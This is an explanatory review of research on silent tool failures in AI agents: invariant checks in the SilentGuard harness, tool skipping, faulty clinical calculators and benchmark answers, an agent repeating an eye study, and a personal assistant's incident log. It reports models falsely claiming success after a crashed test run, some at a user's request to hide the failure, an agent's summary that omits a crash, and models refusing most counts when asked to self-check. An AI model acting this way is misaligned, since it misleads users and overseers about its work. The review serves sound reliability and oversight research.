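The result depends just as much on the scoring method. Gurram's program recalculates the right result and checks the agent's calls and answer against it. When a panel of three language models scored the same 1,085 pairs, the measured increase was only 2.5 points, because the panel compared answers with reference texts that described the task without giving its answer. Gurram also withdrew an earlier estimate that errors spread with a probability of about 0.62, after finding that the old scoring didn't measure whether they spread.

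*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* describes a similar problem. By the sixth call, small models' own earlier mistakes had cut their accuracy by about 70% relative to their accuracy with an error-free history. But an agent that has received a wrong customer number can't know the right one, so a scorer that requires the right number in every later call makes recovery impossible. The paper's remedy is to give credit for a call that continues correctly from the value the agent has.

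### Wrong counts that look normal

In November 2026, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested faults that can't be detected from the response alone, as a negative stock count can. The agent answers questions such as how many of 400 catalogue records describe tumour samples that passed quality control, and the service returns only a number. In a faulted run, the service might ignore a filter, join two conditions with OR instead of AND, or add one to the count, and it repeats the same mistake on every call.

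The table shows how often three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in faulted runs, and their average accuracy on clean tasks.

| Protection | Sol, wrong | Terra, wrong | Luna, wrong | Clean tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| The model runs a consistency check itself | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
| A program runs the check and warns the model | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 71.8% |
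| The same, and the model may answer "cannot be determined" | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| SilentGuard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 98.1% |

Without protection, Sol was the most accurate model on clean tasks but gave wrong answers most often when there were faults. A capable agent writes the right query and then reports whatever the tool returns, even when the data is wrong.

When the models had to run the check themselves, they gave a wrong count in 4.5% of faulted runs on average, but they got only 20.4% of the clean tasks right, apparently because they mostly refused to give a count. An agent that refuses nearly everything makes few errors, so an experiment also has to report results on clean tasks.

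The researchers ran these models on an internal platform at the drug company Genentech and aren't allowed to release the logs, so outsiders can't recount the results. Seven open models showed a similar pattern. They were wrong 74.0% of the time without protection and 1.7% of the time with SilentGuard.

The tests on open models also show why warnings have so little effect. In one condition, a second model saw the results of the consistency check and marked suspicious counts, but the agents still reported the marked count in 77.4% of those runs. Allowing agents to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

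Permission without evidence had almost no effect. The method in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) also had almost no effect. It learns patterns from clean responses and attaches a warning when a new response breaks one, but a wrong count rarely breaks such a pattern, so 72.2% of answers were still wrong.

### How SilentGuard works

SilentGuard is part of the harness, the code that runs the agent's tool calls. It tests invariants, which are facts that must hold between queries if the service works correctly. The main one for counts is

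```
count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)
```

For each count, the harness works as follows:

1. It takes one condition of the query and sends two extra queries, one without the condition and one with its opposite. It repeats this for every condition.
2. If every sum matches, it passes the count to the agent.
3. If a sum doesn't match, it sends the original query again and repeats the check.
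4. If the check fails again, it removes the count from the response and tells the agent not to guess.
5. If the agent still answers with an unverified count, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

Suppose 240 of the 400 records passed quality control and 90 of those are tumour samples, but the service ignores the sample type. (The numbers are invented.)

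| Query | True count | Count the service returns |
|---|---|---|
| passed and tumour | 90 | 240 |
| passed and not tumour | 150 | 240 |
| passed | 240 | 240 |
| tumour and not passed | 40 | 160 |
| tumour | 130 | 400 |

The agent asks for the number of tumour samples that passed and receives 240. To test the sample-type condition, the harness adds the counts for tumour and non-tumour samples that passed. Each is 240, so the sum is 480, but only 240 records passed in total. The check fails, so the harness withholds the count. Testing only the quality condition would have missed the fault, because the counts for samples that passed (240) and didn't pass (160) add up correctly to 400.

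The harness also rejects any request with an input name that isn't in the service's published list. In a test on nine real research services, where the agents' documentation contained one wrong filter name, SilentGuard cut the GPT-5.6 models' wrong answers from 57.8% to 8.9%. For the open models, the name check alone cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%, about the same as the full SilentGuard (21.3%), so it is a sensible safeguard to add first.

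### The cost of withholding, and of repairing

With the open models, SilentGuard increased the time for each run with a fault from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and the tokens from 3,183 to 9,055. It needs up to six extra queries per count but doesn't need an extra model.

SilentGuard's larger drawback is that agents answer fewer requests. It doesn't find the right count, so runs with a fault nearly always end with "cannot be determined". If a quarter of runs contained a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of requests and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong.

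SilentGuard also withholds some correct counts, because a fault can affect the extra queries without changing the original count. After fixing the method, the researchers wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness without a model on 216 tasks. SilentGuard withheld 122 counts, 79 wrong and 43 correct.

The alternative is automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates a failed count by another route and releases it if that route passes its own check. On the faults it was designed for, repair did very well, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, the results were:

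| Method | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Both methods released 53 wrong counts that the check couldn't detect. Repair released another 49 that it had recalculated wrongly and marked as verified. These 49 errors are worse than ordinary silent errors because a user has good reason to trust a number marked as verified.

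No check of this kind can detect errors from a service that is consistently wrong. If a filter for "tumour" also matches "tumour-adjacent" in every query, all the sums still match. When the researchers built a service that adjusted its answers to satisfy the check, SilentGuard caught only 2.8% of the service's wrong counts. The check also can't detect that the agent left out a condition the user asked for.

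### False claims after a visible failure

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured in September 2026 how often models mislead the user after an error that the models can see. Each model received a request and the record of a tool call that had already failed. In one kind of task, the program that runs the tests has crashed. The model can't know whether the tests pass, so saying that they do is a false claim of success.

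Six models answered 100 such tasks twice under each of three sets of instructions, giving 3,600 responses. The default instructions were to give an accurate and helpful answer. The second set added that the model should not claim anything it hadn't observed. The third required an evidence record with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table shows the rate of false success claims.

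| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 5 | Ministral 8B | Nemotron Super 3 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Amazon Nova Micro | Llama 3.1 8B | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34.0% | 29.5% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Told not to claim the unobserved | 3.0% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| Evidence record | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The default rate of 22.8% depends heavily on the requests. In a fifth of the tasks the user demands a choice between fixed options, and in another fifth the user asks the model to hide the failure. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron falsely claimed success in 85% of the forced-choice tasks and almost never in neutral ones. The mix of requests is deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false claims.

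The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8% with the evidence record. But a tool had failed in every task, so the experiment didn't test whether the record would make a model too cautious when its tools work. Zhu and colleagues also don't report a second, independent scoring of the responses, and the scorer would have been able to tell from the four fields which instructions the model had received.

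An evidence record can't reveal a silent failure. In the pneumonia example, the agent would fill the evidence field with the score of 2 that the tool really returned.

### Skipping a tool or ignoring its result

A model can also fail to use a tool that works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. Of these, 250 need no tool. In the other 750, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, such as an unexpected share price. If the answer contains the remembered value, the model didn't rely on the tool.

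Soni distinguishes four failures. The model can skip a needed tool, call it but ignore the result, add invented details to the result, or call a tool needlessly. The first four columns of figures cover the 750 tasks that need a tool, and the last covers the other 250.

| Model | Used the tool properly | Skipped it | Ignored the result | Invented details | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
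| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 84.1% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
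| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.1% | 19.1% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.4% | 21.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5% | 18.9% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 27B-A4B | 73.5% | 24.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 71.5% | 24.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
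| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

In the tasks that needed a tool, skipping it was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. This failure also returns no error, because the model never makes the call. The Llama models called tools in most of the tasks that needed none, but skipped more than a fifth of the calls they needed.

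ToolFailBench rewards a model for trusting its tools even when a result looks wrong, whereas ToolMaze rewards it for distrusting such results. A model that accepts every result would therefore do well on ToolFailBench and badly on ToolMaze. How much a model should trust a tool depends on how likely the tool is to be wrong, which the model often can't tell from the response. SilentGuard avoids this problem by gathering more evidence.

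### How closely injected faults resemble natural ones

Some of the injected faults also occur in real services. Ten of the 15 public research services that SilentGuard's developers tested returned the unfiltered total without an error when a query misnamed a filter. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records when the correct count was 4,225. Six of 14 services silently returned fewer records per page than requested, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. The developers did not check real services for the other faults they injected, such as replacing AND with OR.

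The experiments omit other faults that occur naturally. *SilentProbe* describes one it calls a semantic downgrade, in which the agent weakens its request to fit the options a service documents. The service answers the weaker request correctly, so a researcher can't reproduce this fault by corrupting the tool's output.

How long a fault lasts also affects the results. Half of ToolMaze's silent faults disappear after the first call. On tasks with those faults, sending every call twice completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. It did not help with the real services, which ignored the misnamed filter every time. Sending every call twice also repeated bookings, payments and messages.

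*ParaRecover* (2026) combines mistakes from real runs, which keep the benchmark realistic, with injected ones, which supply enough examples of each type. In its harder tasks, it adds errors to runs that have already gone wrong, since early mistakes often go unnoticed and lead to others. *RSure-Agent* (2026) studies 1,229 runs of agents that analyse satellite images, with no injected errors. It looks for wrong results that the tool returned without reporting an error, and traces which ones reached the final answer.

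Even when a fault is realistic, the result can be hard to interpret. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which reports 1,191 faulted runs, points out that the agent itself decides which contrary evidence it sees. Suppose a tool returns the wrong refund amount and the agent repeats it. The agent may have ignored evidence, if it had already looked up the order and seen the right amount, or it may never have looked up the order at all. An overall rate of accepted faults combines these two cases, which call for different fixes.

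These experiments also do not show how often an agent will be wrong in use, because the researchers set the fault rate. If 2% of requests met a silent fault and the agent reported the wrong value in 75% of those cases, 1.5% of all requests would end in a wrong answer from this cause. Finding the actual fault rate requires examining real tools. Mistakes in a tool's code are especially hard to imitate with random changes, because they often affect only certain inputs, such as an age of exactly 65, and produce the same wrong result every time.

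## Audits and incident records of code that ran but was wrong

To find out whether a tool's code is right, someone has to compare it with the formula it should implement. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, March 2026) does this for the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark used for several of the clinical results above, and reports more than 20 errors. A few, such as a wrong file path for CURB-65, would stop the program, but most let it run and return a wrong number.

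### What the errors do to a patient's result

One of the errors is in CKD-EPI 2021, a formula that estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the formula is

```
filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(-1.2) × 0.9938^age
```

The benchmark's code used 0.7, the value for women, instead of 0.9. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2, the correct formula gives 69, but with 0.7 it gives 51, which is 26% too low. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the rate stays below 60 for three months, so this error could lead to a false diagnosis.

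The table applies four of the audit's corrections to invented patients.

| Calculator | Patient | Original code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney filtration rate | man of 60, creatinine 1.2 mg/dL | 51 | 69 |
| Daily opioid dose, expressed as morphine | fentanyl patch, 25 µg per hour | 3.25 mg | 60 mg |
| Glasgow-Blatchford bleeding score | blood urea nitrogen of 70 mg/dL | 4 points for urea | 6 points for urea |
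| CURB-65 | blood urea nitrogen of 20 mg/dL | 1 point for urea | 0 points for urea |

The audit also found an inverted unit conversion in HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance. Multiplying by a conversion factor instead of dividing by it makes the result wrong by the square of that factor. For blood glucose, where 1 mmol/L is 18 mg/dL, the result would be 324 times too high. Almost anyone would notice an error that large, but a filtration rate of 51 looks normal for an older patient.

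The CURB-65 correction is doubtful. Krohn-Grimberghe raised the limit from "more than 19" to "more than 20" mg/dL, so a patient at exactly 20 loses the point. But 20 mg/dL is about 7.1 mmol/L, above NICE's limit of 7, so the original code was right by NICE's rule. Another correction replaces the liver score MELD-Na with the newer MELD 3.0, which is more a version change than a bug fix. The corrections need checking too. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone, using GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to help review the code.

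A spelling mistake caused one of the worst errors. The Charlson index adds points for a patient's other illnesses, and its code looked for an input called `liver_diease`. In simplified form:

```python
if variables.get("liver_diease") == "mild":
    score += 1
```

Python's `get` returns an empty value when a name doesn't exist, so the code treats every patient as having a healthy liver. Unlike the misspelled `urea_level` argument, this mistake doesn't raise an exception.

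### Wrong reference answers

The benchmark's reference answers come from the same calculators. For *MedCalc-Bench*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 extract the input values from patient notes, had medical professionals correct them, and then computed each reference answer with the program for that calculator. A model's answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference, except that dates and point scores must match exactly. If the reference comes from the faulty kidney formula, a model gets credit for answering 51 but not for the correct answer, 69.

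Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers in the benchmark's original version in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each answer from scratch five times, with web search and Python, and kept a result if at least four runs agreed (or three, with another very close). By this standard, at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the patient's note. In one case, the extracted albumin level was physiologically impossible, perhaps because GPT-4 had confused albumin with haemoglobin. In another, the code counted part of a coma score twice.

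Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the disputed cases, usually without seeing either version. They agreed with Gemini's answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. Because the original was sometimes right, the 27% is an estimate.

Four leading models tested in February 2026 scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original answers than against the new ones. Some of that gap could come from mistakes the models share with Gemini, but the physicians' results suggest most of it is real. The errors also made the original answers worse for training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, the first averaged 38.4% late in training and the second 51.9%.

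These problems also affect how to interpret Zhong and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.5's tools, although those tests used a later, corrected version of the benchmark. Their count of tool errors for the best system includes results that break the benchmark's rules on rounding, date limits or answer format, so some of the "wrong" tools may have followed a different convention. The repair step compared each tool with the benchmark's answers, so it may have helped partly by teaching GPT-5.5 those conventions. If a reference answer were wrong, such a step would replace correct code with wrong code.

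### When models could read the formulas

Krohn-Grimberghe also tested how much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from remembering formulas. The mid-range model GLM-4.6V improved from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 cases when the prompt included each calculator's specification. Detailed instructions on how to work through a case added only half a point.

Krohn-Grimberghe gave the remaining 198 wrongly answered questions to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, which got 140 right. Of the other 58 errors, Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 to the model and 19 to the benchmark, and judged 10 ambiguous. Ten of the 19 came from one mismatched name in APACHE II, a score for intensive-care patients. The mismatch stopped the code from adding points for chronic illness.

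If GPT-5.2 could also solve every case that GLM-4.6V solved, its score would be between 94.7% and 97.4%, depending on how one counts the disputed cases. Krohn-Grimberghe didn't test that assumption. The specifications came from the benchmark's own code, so these scores measure how well a model applies a formula it has read, not whether the formula is right. A model that follows a faulty specification will return a wrong number for the patient.

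### Running the agent again

A simple way to check an answer is to run the agent again and see whether the result changes. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had coding agents based on four models try to fix 50 real bugs in Python projects, five times each, and used the projects' own tests to check whether each patch worked. Mehta counts a task as a silent failure if the agent submitted a patch in all five runs and no patch passed the tests.

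| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Silently failed tasks, out of 50 | Share of failed runs from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

For most tasks, either all five runs succeeded or all five failed. About two thirds of GPT-5's failed runs came from tasks it never solved, where another run would have produced another wrong patch.

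Mehta describes the wrong patches for a task as nearly identical, but the measured overlap is lower than that suggests. On silently failed tasks, two patches from the same model shared 36% to 67% of their distinct code tokens, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 10% for patches from different tasks. Patches for the same bug edit the same part of the program, so they would overlap a good deal even if they contained different mistakes. One of Mehta's examples is better evidence of a repeated mistake. The fix was to remove an automatic data conversion, but in all five runs Claude left the conversion in place and added a warning about it. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

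The models also tended to fail on the same tasks. The silent failures of GPT-5 (19 tasks) and Llama 4 (33 tasks) have a Jaccard overlap of 0.49, which is the number of tasks in both sets divided by the number in either. This means that they shared 17 tasks, compared with about 12 or 13 if the sets were unrelated. Retrying GPT-5's 19 silent failures with Llama 4 would therefore have fixed at most two.

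A second model can still be useful. Sixteen tasks caused silent failures in only one of the four models, though eight of those tasks were not solved by any model. Two models that both fail may also submit different patches, and that difference would be a warning. Mehta doesn't report how similar the wrong patches were, so the overlap of 0.49 doesn't show how often two models would submit the same wrong patch.

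Rerunning helps more if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. If the projects' tests were used to choose among three attempts, GPT-5's success rate would rise from 44% to 58% and Claude's from 65% to 74%. An agent calculating a new patient's risk has no such tests. If it calls the same faulty tool with the same inputs, it will get the same wrong number each time. Ye and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own method, since all five runs used the same model and could misread a scoring rule in the same way.

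Asking the agent to think more carefully first made little difference. GPT-5's success rate was 46.0% when Mehta told it to explain the bug before editing, and 44.0% when it had to write a failing test first. Mehta also gave the models ten tasks in which the bug was already fixed. They edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, so a second agent's decision to change code is also weak evidence that the code was wrong.

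Having the same model review the code in a separate role may not help either. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) confirmed 170 cases in which agents running GPT-4o-mini produced code that passed its functional checks but had a security flaw. Some of the agents had built-in reviewers, but these missed the flaws. The sample can't show how many flaws the reviewers caught, and the model is old.

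### An agent repeats a clinical study

Most of these tests have one right answer, but a data analysis involves many choices, and a wrong one can leave most of the results looking normal. In September 2026, Wu, Fu and colleagues reported in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* how Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They compared the model's results with the original study's code and figures.

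The evaluation covered five stages: choosing a research question, writing a statistical plan, preparing the data, running the analysis and writing up the results. Depending on the setup, the agent started by proposing questions from the data alone, writing its own plan from the study's aims, or carrying out a complete plan it was given.

Wu and colleagues tried each starting point in three modes. In Chat, the user talks to the model, which can't run scripts by itself. In Code, the model writes and runs programs on the user's computer. Cowork gives it the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs. Of these, 18 included an analysis, and one of the 18 produced nothing.

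The agent proposed sensible research questions, and all nine of its plans named the right statistical methods. Its estimates of the typical time until patients reached each outcome were almost identical to one another, but the code behind other results contained errors.

| Error | Runs | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Left out 184 eyes | 7 of the 9 with the agent's own plan | 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 |
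| Included a variable that the plan excluded | all 8 completed runs with a given plan | in four, a hazard ratio of 1.22 to 1.26 instead of 1.43 |
| Reported an effect per letter on the eye chart, not per five letters | 5 | a hazard ratio of 1.075 instead of 1.43 |
| Split the patients' follow-up into too many rows | 1 | a concordance of 0.867 instead of 0.749 |
| Reversed the direction of an effect | 1 | better initial vision seemed to shorten the benefit |
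| Reported a drug benefit that the original study didn't find | 1 | a recommendation in favour of one drug |

The hazard ratio here compares how quickly patients with better and worse initial vision reach good vision. A value of 1.43 means that patients who read five more letters at the start reach good vision at a 43% higher rate. Concordance measures how well the statistical model ranks patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

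The eyes were missing because the code used a strict comparison, which excluded eyes exactly at a limit that the original analysis included. This mistake occurred in all six runs in Chat and Code modes, so comparing the runs with one another would have shown perfect agreement. It mostly disappeared when the plan specified who belonged in the group.

The plan said to exclude one variable, the number of injections a patient had received, and explained why, but the agent included it anyway. More generally, good plans didn't guarantee good code. One of the two best plans led to a crash, and the least specific plan led to the right number of eyes.

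Wu and colleagues didn't test which errors non-experts would notice, but the outputs give a fair idea. Someone without the original study couldn't tell that 184 eyes were missing, since 5,794 is a believable number and the typical times hardly changed. A reader has to check the formula in the code to find the extra variable. The inflated concordance is perhaps the most misleading error, because it looks like a better result. The figure of 1.075 per letter is correct (raised to the fifth power, it gives about 1.44), but a reader could mistake it for a much weaker effect.

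The reversed effect is easier to question. The agent itself called the result paradoxical before confidently explaining it, and an eye doctor might well have objected without reading any code. A crashed run was also visible at the time, but the summary came from a corrected rerun and didn't mention the crash.

The original analysis was also flawed, because its code treated measurements from the same patient as independent and several variables violated an assumption of the statistical model. No run tested that assumption until the researchers asked for such checks in a later round, when 17 of 18 runs carried them out. The agent can therefore do checks that it doesn't do unprompted. The study covers one model and one carefully cleaned dataset, with three runs per condition, so its counts are better evidence of which errors occur than of how common they are.

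### Eight weeks of incidents in one system

A deployed agent can go on failing for weeks, whereas experiments end after a few hours. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026), an independent researcher, recorded 22 silent failures between April and June 2026 in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, which nearly always passed.

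| Class of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaves differently from the developer's | 1 | a monitoring script died on an invalid character |
| The code assumes something untrue | 4 | the model left out a line, and every later field moved up one place |
| An error disappears or loses its cause on the way | 5 | an exhausted quota reached the user as "502: Bad Gateway" |
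| The model turns an error into a believable story | 4 | a false report of a crisis at an AI company |
| A step never happened, or the diagnostic tool failed | 8 | nobody scheduled a finished job, so it never ran |

The false report shows how a small coding fault can reach a user as news:

1. A malformed character in some collected text cut a request short.
2. The service rejected the request with an error message.
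3. A logging function wrote that message to the same output that the next step read as data.
4. A language model, asked to find themes in the data, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest.

Sending log messages to a separate output stopped this chain. The model in step 4 had received text about errors with nothing to show that it came from the assistant's own software.

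After 15 incidents, Wu reviewed the automatic checks and found that they had prevented none of the 15 and given partial warning of two. Wu judged that, with the checks added afterwards, 13 of the 15 (87%) would be blocked at least in part if they happened again. The original checks may still have been useful, because an error they caught in time never became an incident. The 87% is a judgement about known failures rather than a count of later attempts that the checks stopped.

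For several months, the program that ran the checks reported success for 67 that had never worked, because it looked for their code in the wrong field and found nothing. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that the new check for it didn't report the violation. A related fault prolonged the 60-day failure of backups to an external drive. The operating system was blocking the diagnostic tools as well as the backups, and the tools' empty output looked like a sign that nothing was wrong.

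A person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the failures, for example by remarking that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu later added a language model to criticise the previous day's output. It found real problems, including two bugs in itself, but also wrongly reported that a message had been cut off.

A record from one system can prove that a kind of failure happens and explain how, as the false report does, but it can't show how often other systems fail. Wu ran the assistant and classified its failures with Claude's help, without an independent reviewer. An operator who reads the output less closely would find a smaller share of the failures by reading it. The record also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, which could include those that have lasted longest.

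### Which checks would have caught these errors

The most direct check on a tool is to compare its results with values from an independent source. This would have exposed the error in the kidney formula at the first male patient with known results. AgentMD's annotators mostly lacked an independent source, because they checked most results against the same abstracts that GPT-4 had read. A test whose expected answers come from the tool's own code can only show that the code hasn't changed. Reference values suit a library of tools because one set of tests serves every later request. A new data analysis usually has no reference values, and the eye study shows that even a published analysis can have faults.

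Random test cases, such as the eight that Zhong and colleagues used for each calculator, often miss rare branches of the code. If one patient in 20 needs a certain branch, eight random cases have a 66% chance of missing it. They also rarely include a value exactly at a limit. A developer can test both sides of every limit, which for CURB-65 means ages 64 and 65, breathing rates of 29 and 30, and urea levels of 7.0 and 7.1 mmol/L. In the clinical analysis, testing one eye exactly at the limit would have revealed the strict comparison. The developer must take the expected result at each limit from a guideline and, as the dispute over 19 and 20 mg/dL shows, must decide which guideline to use.

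Another kind of test doesn't require a known answer. *LabFactory* (2026), a system that constructs scientific tools, varies the wording of a question, the order of its fields and the spelling of its units, and the result should stay the same. Its clinical calculator also flags inputs with inconsistent units or implausible values, and the model then extracts them again.

Tools can go further and require a unit with every measurement:

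```python
def urea_in_mmol(value, unit):
    if unit == "mmol/L urea":
        return value
    if unit == "mg/dL urea nitrogen":
        return value * 0.357
    raise ValueError("unknown unit: " + unit)
```

If the agent in the pneumonia example passes 15 with the unit from the laboratory report, the function converts it to 5.4 and the patient gets the correct score of 1. If it leaves the unit out, Python stops with an exception instead of silently returning a wrong score. The function won't prevent an error if the model labels the 15 as mmol/L, or if the conversion is the wrong way round, as in HOMA-IR. But it puts each conversion in one place, where a few tests can cover it.

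Recording a tool's version matters when the rules it applies change. Ye and colleagues give the example of methadone, an opioid whose dose doctors convert to an equivalent amount of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied doses above 60 mg a day by 12, and the current figure is 4.7, so 80 mg counts as 960 mg of morphine under the older rule and 376 mg under the current one. Some state guidelines still seem to use the older rule. With a stored version number, a hospital can see why two results differ and which patients' results to recalculate after a correction, though not which result is right. Benchmarks also need version numbers. MedCalc-Bench, for example, has had several releases with different answers.

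In the eye study, the final summaries mostly matched the program's output, so a human reviewer who only compared the two would have missed the main errors. The reviewer needed to check who was in the analysis, which variables were in the formula and how many rows the data had. Looking over the output also helps, as the assistant's record shows, but it finds only errors that make the output look odd.

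Reviewers can also miss errors in material someone else has prepared. Medical professionals checked the values in MedCalc-Bench before its release, and many answers were still wrong. Working out the answer without seeing the agent's result is a stronger check, but it takes far more time. To save time, Ye and colleagues sent their physicians only the cases where the old and new answers differed. The physicians never see an error that both answers share, so a hospital using this method should also have them work through a random sample of the cases where the answers agree.
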